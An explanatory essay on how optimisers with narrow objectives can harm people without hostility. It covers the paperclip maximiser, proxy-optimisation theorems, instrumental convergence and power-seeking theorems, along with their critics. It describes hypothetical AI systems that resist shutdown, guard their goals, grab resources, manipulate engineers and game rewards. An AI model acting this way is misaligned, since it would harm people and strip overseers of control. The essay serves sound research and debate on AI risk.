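# How systems that pursue a narrow goal can harm people on a large scale without meaning them ill

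## What it means to harm people without hostile goals

A system can seriously harm people on a large scale without any hostility toward them if it pursues a narrow goal that takes no account of them and treats them as material, tools or obstacles. This claim is most familiar from debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where people use it to answer the objection that machines have no reason to turn on anyone because they feel no hatred or ambition. It can also apply to a company that maximises profit or a ministry that has to meet a quota, and there is a much longer record of how companies and ministries behave than of how AI systems do.

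*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, because words like fear and resentment make the danger seem to depend on a machine developing human-like hostility. A system may select a harmful action only because it improves the system's prospects of completing a task. According to the paper, whether a given system behaves this way depends on its objective, environment and constraints, and it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. The claim is that systems can behave this way, and much of the disagreement is about how broadly that applies.

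In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 had just seen a checkers program learn to play far better than its creator. Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

### Optimisers, objectives and goals

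An *instrumental optimiser* is a system that chooses the actions that best advance a given objective and weighs everything else only by its effect on that objective. The *objective* is what people set, train or reward the system to increase. Russell calls this arrangement the standard model of AI and says it also appears in related fields, where control engineers minimise a cost function, economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit, and statisticians minimise a loss.

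An optimiser takes the available action *a* with the highest expected score, E[*U* | *a*], where *U* is the score its objective gives to an outcome. If *U* counts only paperclips, two plans that yield the same number of clips tie, even if one of them destroys a city, and a plan that yields one more clip beats them both. *U* contains no term for the city's inhabitants, positive or negative. An optimiser can still be kind, since altruism, as Russell points out, means giving substantial weight to other people's well-being when comparing futures. The harm therefore has to come from what *U* omits or measures badly.

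A system's goal often fails to capture what people care about, because people can seldom write that down. They use a *proxy* instead, which is a simpler, measurable objective that stands in for the real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the rewards in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does) as proxies, and adds that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain them. One well-known agent earned its reward by keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none.

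An agent seeks a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that a wide range of final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, such as survival and resources. There are formal results on this claim. An online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *Instrumental Convergence*, compares this to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all stop for fuel. A *hostile goal* is a final goal that includes harm to certain people, so that their suffering or death counts as success.

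In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that high intelligence would not by itself lead a system to drop a narrow goal as silly. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and claims that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. This is a thesis about what is logically possible, and is not an estimate of how often anyone would build such a system.

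The claim that AI systems can harm people by pursuing a narrow goal needs only a behavioural sense of "goal". Some people deny that AI systems have goals at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom attributed the harm to human values imprinted into the model. Another treated any harmful action outside human intention as "pursuing a goal", even if the goal comes about differently from a human one. Russell uses the word similarly when he describes the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses rising glucose and so tends to get more of it. The bacterium has no brain, and it will follow a glucose gradient every time, even one that leads only to poison.

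### Harm as the aim, as a means and as a side effect

Suppose a man sets fire to a house with a tenant inside. If he hates her and wants her dead, he fails if she escapes. If he wants to silence her as a witness, he also fails if she escapes, but he would have had no reason to set the fire had he known she wasn't going to testify. If he wants the insurance money and she happens to be asleep upstairs, her escape doesn't affect his plan. He has a hostile goal only in the first case, where he wants to harm her for its own sake. In the second, harming her is a means to an end, and in the third, it is a side effect that he accepts or never notices.

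A man who kills a witness to silence her kills her deliberately, even if he has nothing against her. Describing an AI as indifferent can obscure the fact that it too could harm people deliberately. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which defines intention for artificial agents, counts an outcome as intended if it is instrumental in achieving the result the agent desires. The definition excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, a surgical robot operates to save a patient, but the patient dies; the surgery was a cause of the death, but the robot did not intend it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) requires that if an agent directly intends a result, it also directly intends whatever it must bring about to achieve it. By either standard, an optimiser that has to injure people to reach its goal injures them intentionally, even if it bears them no ill will.

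Side effects are less clear-cut. Jeremy Bentham coined the term "oblique intent" for results that a person brings about alongside the one he is after. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the law treats such results as intended if they were extremely likely, even if the person did not desire them. The paper excludes results that the agent could not have foreseen, so "accident" in the strict sense covers only harm that nobody saw coming. If intelligence includes skill at prediction, a more capable optimiser will foresee more of its side effects, and a larger share of the damage it does will be harm that it predicted and gave no weight.

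The hostility may also belong to someone other than the AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) separates catastrophes that follow from an AI's own goals from those in which an AI faithfully serves malicious people. By the paper's definition, a fully aligned system pursues human goals, and some humans have terrible ones. A machine with no feelings about its victims can carry out its owner's hatred very efficiently. A search for hostile goals therefore has to cover whoever set the objective as well as the system.

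### Input, lever, obstacle, bystander

Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying that a person in charge of a hydroelectric project need not be "an evil ant-hater" to flood an anthill. A dam can also illustrate other things that happen to people who live near a project, since they can have at least four roles in the plan.

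The labourers who cut the tunnels and breathe the rock dust are *inputs*, which production uses up. The voters are *levers*. The company needs them to approve the scheme, so it runs advertisements about blackouts until they do. A family that will not sell its farm on the valley floor is an *obstacle*, which the company has to remove before the water can rise. The fishermen downstream whose catch collapses are *bystanders*. The company needs nothing from them, and its plan would work just as well if the fish survived.

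People's roles do not correspond one to one with whether the harm they suffer is a means or a side effect. The company uses the labourers as a means because it needs their work, but their lung disease is a side effect that is of no use to it. Evicting the farm family, by contrast, is itself the means. People can also change roles, as ants cannot. A fisherman who takes the company to court changes from a bystander into an obstacle. Hawking's comparison is too gentle in this respect, because people notice what is happening to them and interfere, which gives an optimiser a reason to act against them that it never has against ants. The comparison may be too harsh in another respect, because an optimiser has reason to keep a useful input available. Indifference alone therefore does not determine whether people end up dead, overworked or left in peace.

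### Paperclips, tumours and atoms

The best-known illustration of the claim is the paperclip maximiser, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom first uses it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He writes that a superintelligence (an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field) could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later in the paper, he supposes that well-meaning programmers have built such a machine by mistake. It starts turning first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

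Anyone who tries to change the machine's goal is an obstacle. In the 2003 version, everyone else is a bystander whose planet becomes a factory. That passage, which illustrated a point about motives, mentions neither bodies nor atoms, though in later retellings the machine turns human bodies into paperclips. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom writes that human beings might be potential threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". By 2014 he was including both ideas in the story, telling the Huffington Post that humans might switch the machine off and that their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

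Russell's cancer-cure machine harms people differently, by using them as test subjects. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. It has to keep people alive, at least for the length of a trial. It causes the tumours deliberately, as a means to its goal, while the deaths that follow when a compound fails are side effects. Unlike a count of paperclips, its objective does relate to people, because a quick cure is a proxy for less suffering from cancer. But the machine pursues that proxy in a way that adds to the suffering.

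David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes Russell's passage and doubts that such a machine is likely. He argues that a reward can go badly wrong if engineers have to write it into an agent as one simple instruction, but that nobody has shown that a superintelligent system would need to receive its goals in such a primitive form. Language models already understand a good deal about morality. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

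Thorstad's argument is a fair objection to the picture of a genie that takes every instruction literally. But a chatbot's answer to a question about tumours is thin evidence of how an agent would behave in the middle of a task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that an AI might recognise what people really want and still follow the objective they gave it. However, Thorstad's argument does expose a limit of the thought experiments. They show that the idea of a machine harming everyone without hating anyone is coherent, but not that such a machine is likely.

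The most famous one-line version of the claim comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which existed in draft by 31 August 2006 and appeared in 2008 in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People usually quote the sentence alone, but in the chapter it follows a passage about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI with that ability could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its target, without robot armies or blackmail, and that this would be fatal unless the AI chose specifically according to how the changes would affect living things and people.

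The remark treats people as raw material, and it assumes a machine so powerful that nobody can be much of an obstacle to it. Taken literally, it is a weak explanation of why a machine would use human bodies, since eight billion people at some 50 kilograms each make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. It is stronger as a statement about indifference. If a system rebuilds the planet for its own purposes, people survive only if it makes an exception for them, and a narrow objective includes no such exception. The newer supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, puts much more emphasis on people as obstacles. Humans might shut the AI down, attack its infrastructure or build a rival superintelligence, and each of these gives it a reason to take away their ability to interfere. The supplement states that "the issue is not malice, but indifference," though most of the steps it then lists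 are directed at people.

### What the evidence has to answer

The mechanism operates outside thought experiments if optimisers harm people because the harmful action scores well. The strongest evidence of this is that the harm rises or falls when somebody changes the objective or the incentives. Bad outcomes alone are not enough evidence, since incompetence and bad luck also cause many of them.

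A massacre that an official ordered to meet a target is evidence that narrow goals can cause mass harm without hostility, but only to the extent that neither the official nor whoever set the target wanted the victims dead for other reasons. Few historical cases fully meet this condition. How wrong it is to use someone as a means is a separate question, and an act can be monstrous without being hostile.

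Thorstad separates three increasingly strong claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophe of this kind would require a system capable of overpowering everyone, with an objective that gives so little weight to anything else that the system would sacrifice humanity's future to achieve it. A courier firm that wears out its drivers' knees is evidence that the mechanism exists, but not evidence about whether it could lead to extinction.

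## How an objective that leaves people out takes resources from them

When money, land or energy is limited, an optimiser whose objective leaves people out gets a higher score by moving their share to something the objective includes. Russell (2014) wrote more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for rather than what they want.

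Russell's remark that this "often" happens doesn't specify when it happens or how bad it gets. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the remark into a mathematical model and proved theorems about both questions.

### A world with a budget

The model describes the state of the world as a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people value. An attribute can be the amount of beauty in the world or the well-being of one particular person, as the philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). True value, *U*, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

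The world cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. A constraint function *C*, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. It works like a budget, because increasing any attribute uses some of it up. Each attribute has a lower bound.

The machine gets a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and rises with each of them. The machine then changes the world step by step, always staying within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model places no other conditions on the route or the method.

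According to Theorem 1, if this process settles at some final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose the process has settled while one omitted attribute, such as worker safety, is still above its minimum. Lowering safety slightly would not change the proxy, which does not include it, but would free some of the budget. Spending that on an attribute the proxy does include would raise the proxy. The state was therefore not the best one available, and the machine would not have stopped there.

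A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that the assumptions about which quantities rise together were "doing a lot of work". The result does depend heavily on them. Maintaining the neglected attribute has to use resources, and the optimiser has to be able to turn the resources it saves into more of what it is after. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to expect an optimiser to spoil a mountain view that takes no resources to preserve, unless the mountain contains ore the optimiser could use.

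### Output and safety

Suppose a factory chooses its output *x* and its safety *y*, where neither can be negative and *x*² + *y*² ≤ 100. True value is *x* + *y*. The factory starts at (7, 7), where value is 14. This is close to the maximum of about 14.14, reached when *x* and *y* are both about 7.07.

If an optimiser maximises output alone, it ends at (10, 0), and value falls from 14 to 10. Along the way, each additional unit of output requires a larger cut in safety. Near the start, a small increase in output reduces safety by about the same amount, but raising output from 9.9 to 10 reduces safety by 1.4 units. The optimiser makes that change too, because safety has no weight in its objective. It cuts safety as a means of raising output, while the injuries that follow are a side effect.

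If a regulator requires *y* to be at least 6, the same optimiser ends at (8, 6), where value is again 14. Theorem 1 still applies because the rule only raises the lower bound, so safety falls to exactly 6. The rule works because someone knew in advance that safety mattered, could measure it and picked a sensible minimum. A minimum of 1 would have left the factory at about (9.95, 1), with a value of 10.95.

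The example is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen in more than one way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how developers train AI models, describes a proxy that correlates with real quality early in training but breaks down later, when superficial features dominate the score. The measure contains errors, and hard optimisation favours outputs that benefit from them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation goes from helpful to useless to harmful as very large errors become more common relative to the variation in the true goal.

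The factory counts its ten units of output correctly. The harm comes entirely from what the optimiser gave up to get them, so measuring output more accurately would not help the workers.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be optimal. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

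Suppose that, for every level of true value *u*, the states that fit the budget and are worth at least *u* form a compact set. Then for any *u*, any proxy that leaves something out, and any attribute it leaves out, optimisation eventually brings true value down to *u* or below if the lower bound on that attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, an optimiser could push at least one incomplete proxy to its maximum while true value keeps returning to *u* or better.

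A set of points is compact if it includes its edges and does not extend forever in any direction. In this model, that means changing the world far enough in any one direction either exceeds the budget or leaves a world worth less than *u*. The usual reason is diminishing returns. If each further unit of output adds less value for the resources it uses, more output cannot keep making up for growing losses of safety.

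The proof resembles the earlier one. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least *u*. If the lower bound allows it, reducing an unmentioned attribute in that state frees resources to raise a mentioned one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth *u* or more, so it must be worth less than *u*. Once the optimiser's proxy score stays above that maximum, the optimiser can only be in states worth less than *u*.

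The factory example cannot illustrate this because its constraint uses squares, which are positive even for negative numbers, so pushing safety below zero would use up the budget instead of freeing it. Neth gives an example with the constraint 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20 and true value *x* + *y*. If *y* cannot go below zero, maximising *x* leads to about (4.25, 0), with a value of 4.25. If *y* can fall to −10, it leads to about (4.32, −10), with a value of −5.7. The ten-unit drop in *y* gains only 0.07 of a unit of *x*. As the lower bound on *y* falls further, the loss grows without limit.

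The severity of the harm depends heavily on how bad the neglected attribute can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that neglects a community's well-being, which can get quite bad. If a system neglects whether people can breathe the air, the worst possible outcome is much worse.

### When neglect still makes things better

If the factory instead starts at (4, 4), value is 8 and the factory is using less than a third of its budget. An optimiser that maximises output still ends at (10, 0), but now value rises from 8 to 10. If the optimiser uses the spare budget first, output rises to about 9.2 while safety stays at 4, and value reaches 13.2. It then goes too far by cutting safety to raise output further, and value falls to 10.

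Neth, whose paper is forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, uses a case like this against Theorem 2. In his example, which starts at (2, 2), compactness holds, but maximising *x* raises value from 4 to about 4.25. "The lower bound rescues us," he writes, because *y* cannot fall any further. Theorem 2 shows that optimisation would be ruinous if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be that low. Compactness is therefore too weak to explain when proxies do damage.

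He also argues that it is too strong, because it rules out every measure of value that has a worst possible score. Proxies can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose someone converts the values in his example to a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps every state in the same order. The optimiser ends up where it did before, but every feasible state is now worth at least 0, including those with *y* at minus a million, so the set is unbounded and therefore not compact.

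Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one attribute that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum. When it holds, optimising the proxy misses the best outcome, because it drives all of those attributes to their minimum. Neth defends the condition heuristically by analogy with bargaining. If the attributes were people dividing a fixed stock of resources, a fair agreement would give something to at least one person who was absent from the negotiation.

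Minimal Balance can fail. If a unit of the measured good is worth twice as much as a unit of the unmeasured one and always takes the same resources to produce, it is best to put everything into the measured good, and the narrow objective does no damage. Even where the condition holds, it guarantees a loss only compared with the best possible world. The factory satisfies the condition from either starting point, because the optimum includes 7.07 units of safety, yet from (4, 4) the optimiser still improves on the status quo.

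Neth prefers a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds when some attribute the proxy leaves out is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than doing nothing would have. In the factory, the best state with no safety is (10, 0), worth 10. Actual Balance therefore holds at (7, 7), which is worth 14, and fails at (4, 4), which is worth 8. It also fails at (7, 7) if safety has to be at least 6, because (8, 6) is worth 14 too. In all three cases it correctly indicates whether optimising the proxy leaves things worse.

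Actual Balance does so partly because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. By Theorem 1, the attribute will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance is the premise that this would be worse than what we have. Still, it replaces an abstract condition with one that people can debate in a particular case. It also requires weaker assumptions about value than compactness does. One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that a single number could capture human preferences, but Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which can be incomplete.

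These conditions all concern total value, which can rise even when some people end up worse off. When the factory goes from (4, 4) to (10, 0), the total rises by 2, but safety falls from 4 to 0. If *y* stands for the workers' well-being, they have lost everything the model allows them to lose, while whoever benefits from output has gained more than the workers lost. Theorem 1 is enough to show that anyone whose welfare requires resources, who is left out of the objective and who starts above their minimum welfare will be worse off when the process settles. Neth's conditions determine whether everyone taken together is worse off too.

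### Counting everyone, at the wrong rate

An obvious response is to write an objective that leaves nothing out. Neth mentions proxies that include everything but combine it too simply, for example by adding two attributes without knowing how much each matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up that suggestion, using proxies that rise with every attribute people care about and differ from true value only in how they trade one attribute off against another.

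They prove that if the range of possible states is limited, the worst outcome that a proxy counting every attribute can produce depends on the states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. For any one of these states, however little people value it, some such proxy leads an optimiser there. In one of their examples, an automated restaurant's objective has to include both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Some objectives that rise with both still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely.

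The same thing happens in a milder form in the factory example. If safety has a weight of one and output a weight of ten, the optimiser settles at about 9.95 for output and 1 for safety, with a true value of about 10.9. That is hardly better than ignoring safety. Including people in the objective protects them only if the weight is roughly right.

Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that such proxies exist. Some of their other results depend on very strange proxies. In a world with continuous states, they construct a harmful proxy by taking true value and adding a thin spike at the worst possible state. The proxy matches true value almost everywhere, but the optimiser steers towards the spike. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce,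 which their model does not cover.

### Two repairs and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to prevent the damage. One is to limit the machine's impact by requiring it to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the designer gives it a proxy that matches true value as long as those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The factory at (4, 4) would then keep its 4 units of safety and raise output to about 9.2, for a value of 13.2. At (7, 7), it could barely raise output at all.

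This repair is hard in practice because the machine has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also doubted that it is desirable. If a tree is growing nearby and its height is not in the proxy, the machine has to keep cutting the tree back to its original height. The repair suits a world where only the machine changes anything.

The other repair is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new objective or turns it off. The person chooses the objective by comparing each attribute's *sensitivity*, the value gained for each bit of budget spent on it. With 9.2 units of output and 4 of safety, the factory gets about 2.3 times as much value from spending on safety as on output. So the person tells the machine to maximise safety and stops it when the two sensitivities are equal,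 which happens at the optimum.

This depends on several assumptions. The machine must waste nothing, so that whatever it takes from a neglected attribute goes into one its objective includes. Otherwise, it could destroy a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in output, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to turn it off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly relative to how often people intervene, and must not hinder them. If people can combine both repairs, the process converges on the best possible state, provided that value and costs are suitably smooth and show diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each repair is hard to implement even on its own.

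The more basic difficulty, which the same reviewer pointed out, is that anyone who could calculate the sensitivities would already know true value and could simply give that to the machine. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters. He suggests a less ambitious approach: optimise the best proxy available and stop when things start to get worse. This does not require measuring every attribute, but somebody still has to notice the decline. That may be hard if the damage shows up late or if other things are making life worse at the same time, and noticing does not help if the machine prevents people from switching it off.

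### Uncertainty, speed and useful people

The optimiser in the model can predict exactly what each of its actions will do. Neth shows that the results still hold under some uncertainty if each attribute stands for an expected amount. But value then depends only on averages, and people may also care about several things going wrong together. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat both the environment and the designer's preferences as unknown, and the designer can convey only a limited amount of information about those preferences to the agent.

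In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an agent that acts at random is safe because doing great damage takes skill. An untrained robot, for example, falls over. But a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, unless its designer has supplied a prohibitive amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces something useful. They also observe that most known cases of systems exploiting their objectives have been benign. This is consistent with their argument, but equally consistent with the view that the danger is overstated.

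The theorems also describe only where the process ends, not whether it takes an afternoon or a thousand years. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. This is a serious gap in any argument from these theorems to a catastrophe, since people usually notice when a factory is becoming dangerous, and a slow decline gives them time to act. It is also unclear whether real systems push any objective to its limit. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, called the paper a nice formalisation, but said he did not much like the model of AI risk in which a system maximises the wrong function. He thought he was probably in the minority.

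Finally, the model leaves out people whose welfare raises output. Its constraint has to rise with every attribute, so making a worker healthier or safer always leaves less room for output. But workers who are exhausted or injured produce less. Suppose that the factory's constraint is instead *x*² + (*y* − 3)² ≤ 100, so that the first three units of safety make more output possible and any further safety makes less possible. Maximising output now leads to (10, 3). The optimiser would raise safety to 3 in a factory that had none and cut it to 3 in a factory that had 7, in both cases to increase output and without concern for the workers. The people it needs keep only as much safety as maximises output, and that amount can change if a machine becomes able to do their job.

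## Why many different goals favour survival, resources and control

The factory optimiser had a fixed budget, and its operators could change its objective or turn it off at will. Outside the model, a system could try to enlarge its budget and stop people from interfering. The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect both from systems with very different goals, including goals that sound harmless. The thesis has serious critics, and the theorems behind it prove less than people often think.

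### Where people come into the argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

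*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes at length Omohundro's opening example, a robot that plays chess. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, the robot will resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". None of this is part of the rules of chess, but it helps the robot win, because it can't win games while switched off and can search more moves with more computers. People matter to the robot because they own the other computers and can switch it off.

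Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with whatever else they want. His 2012 paper lists five things that would similarly help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system that survives and keeps its present goal can continue working towards it. Intelligence and technology let it get more out of the same materials, and resources give it more materials to work with.

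A system pursuing anything on that list has to deal with people, even though the list doesn't mention them. People own or use most of the land, electricity and computers within reach, so a system that needs more of these has to buy, borrow or take them. People could also switch the system off or retrain it, so protecting itself and its goal means preventing that. An owner who refuses to sell is an obstacle, as is an engineer who might switch the system off, but the system can also use people, for example by persuading the engineer to leave it running.

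A system with a modest goal can still keep using resources indefinitely. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the objective doesn't penalise checking and no other action scores higher, the machine will keep checking forever. It will eventually stop if the objective subtracts even a little for each check.

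Bostrom also lists circumstances in which the usual reasons do not apply. An agent might change its own final goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. It might not need more intelligence if it has reliable expert advice, and it might leave resources alone if they are hard to get or rivals already hold them. He writes that competition between powerful agents complicates the argument in ways that nobody fully understands. His clearest case is therefore a superintelligence without serious rivals. Even that system might cooperate with people for as long as they helped its goal more than they hindered it.

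### A fork with four endings

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of the informal argument into theorems. They were responding to researchers who suspected that the whole worry came from imagining machines as people. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that leads, perhaps with some randomness, to another state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

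Suppose a machine stands at a fork. One path leads to Off. The other leads to a junction, from which it can go on to A, B or C. All four endings are permanent.

Power, in this theory, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a given state, Turner and colleagues ask how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there, and average the answer over many possible reward functions:

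POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent collects starting from state *s*, and *R* is the reward for being in *s* at the start. The formula subtracts *R* because the agent does not control where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the machine's power at Off is 1/2, because it can only get that one state's reward. At the junction it can pick the best of three endings, whose reward averages 3/4. The machine has more power at the junction because it has more endings to choose from, whichever one it favours.

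### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and consider all the versions made by shuffling which states get which rewards. An action "tends to be optimal" over another if, whichever reward function one starts from, it is the better choice under at least as many versions as the other is. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions.

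If a reward function makes Off the best ending, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A the best ending, so the machine should take the path to the junction. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours Off has its own counterpart that favours staying on, and those that favour Off cannot be the majority. The same reasoning applies whenever the options down one path include a relabelled copy of the options down the other, provided that the machine cannot reach either set by another route.

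In the example, each ranking that puts Off first has three counterparts that put another ending first, made by swapping Off's reward with A's, B's or C's. The four endings can be ranked in 24 ways. Off comes first in 6 of these, and another ending comes first in 18. If all the rankings are equally likely, staying on is best in 3 cases out of 4.

This figure assumes that the machine is patient and that no two endings have the same reward. If γ is 0, only the reward of the next state counts. That state is either Off or the junction, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the preference for staying on disappears. Ties also weaken the preference. If three of the four endings have a reward of 1 and the fourth has a reward of 0, staying on is optimal whichever ending has the 0, but Off is equally good in three of the four cases. An agent whose goal is met equally well by nearly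 any outcome therefore has little reason to avoid being off.

Turner and colleagues illustrate survival with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns of play. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score. A patient agent also tends not to settle in any one spot, such as the middle of a room, but it can pass through that spot and leave again, whereas it cannot leave shutdown.

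Even in the model, moving to a less powerful position is sometimes the better choice. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn at random, the move to the less powerful position has a 2/3 probability of being optimal, because for most goals the more powerful position is a detour. Similarly, a driver going to a side street gains nothing by first visiting the motorway junction, even though she could reach many places from there.

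### The resources and people missing from the model

These theorems concern a single agent and a map of states. They don't model other people, who might switch the agent off or own resources. Turner and colleagues infer that patient optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, but write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek power tend to disempower others. The same mathematics also implies some kinds of restraint. For example, an agent in a room with a vase tends to avoid breaking it straight away, because that would leave the agent with fewer options.

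An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximise the total of what it values in each. The agent does not mind draining a region to which it is indifferent, and it strictly prefers to do so if the resources would produce more value elsewhere. This is much like the factory that ran down safety to raise output. If people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, they lose what they need. Both models assume this indifference, and neither indicates how often it holds.

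### Nine ways to retire

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues fall well short of showing that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, the strongest of the three claims he distinguishes. The theorems bear most directly on shutdown. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown explains why people could not easily stop it, but not why it would try. The theorems also define power without regard to how it is used, so an agent could seek it to save whales.

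His most inventive objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, which has many states. An agent inside can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave, and it only runs some harmless internal process there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then favours going in. With nine dream states against A, B and C, and all rankings equally likely, entering Dreamland is best in 9 cases out of 12, the same three-to-one margin by which staying on beat shutdown before.

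Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If agents really would retire to Dreamland, designers could remove the danger simply by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do, even when there is only one shutdown state.

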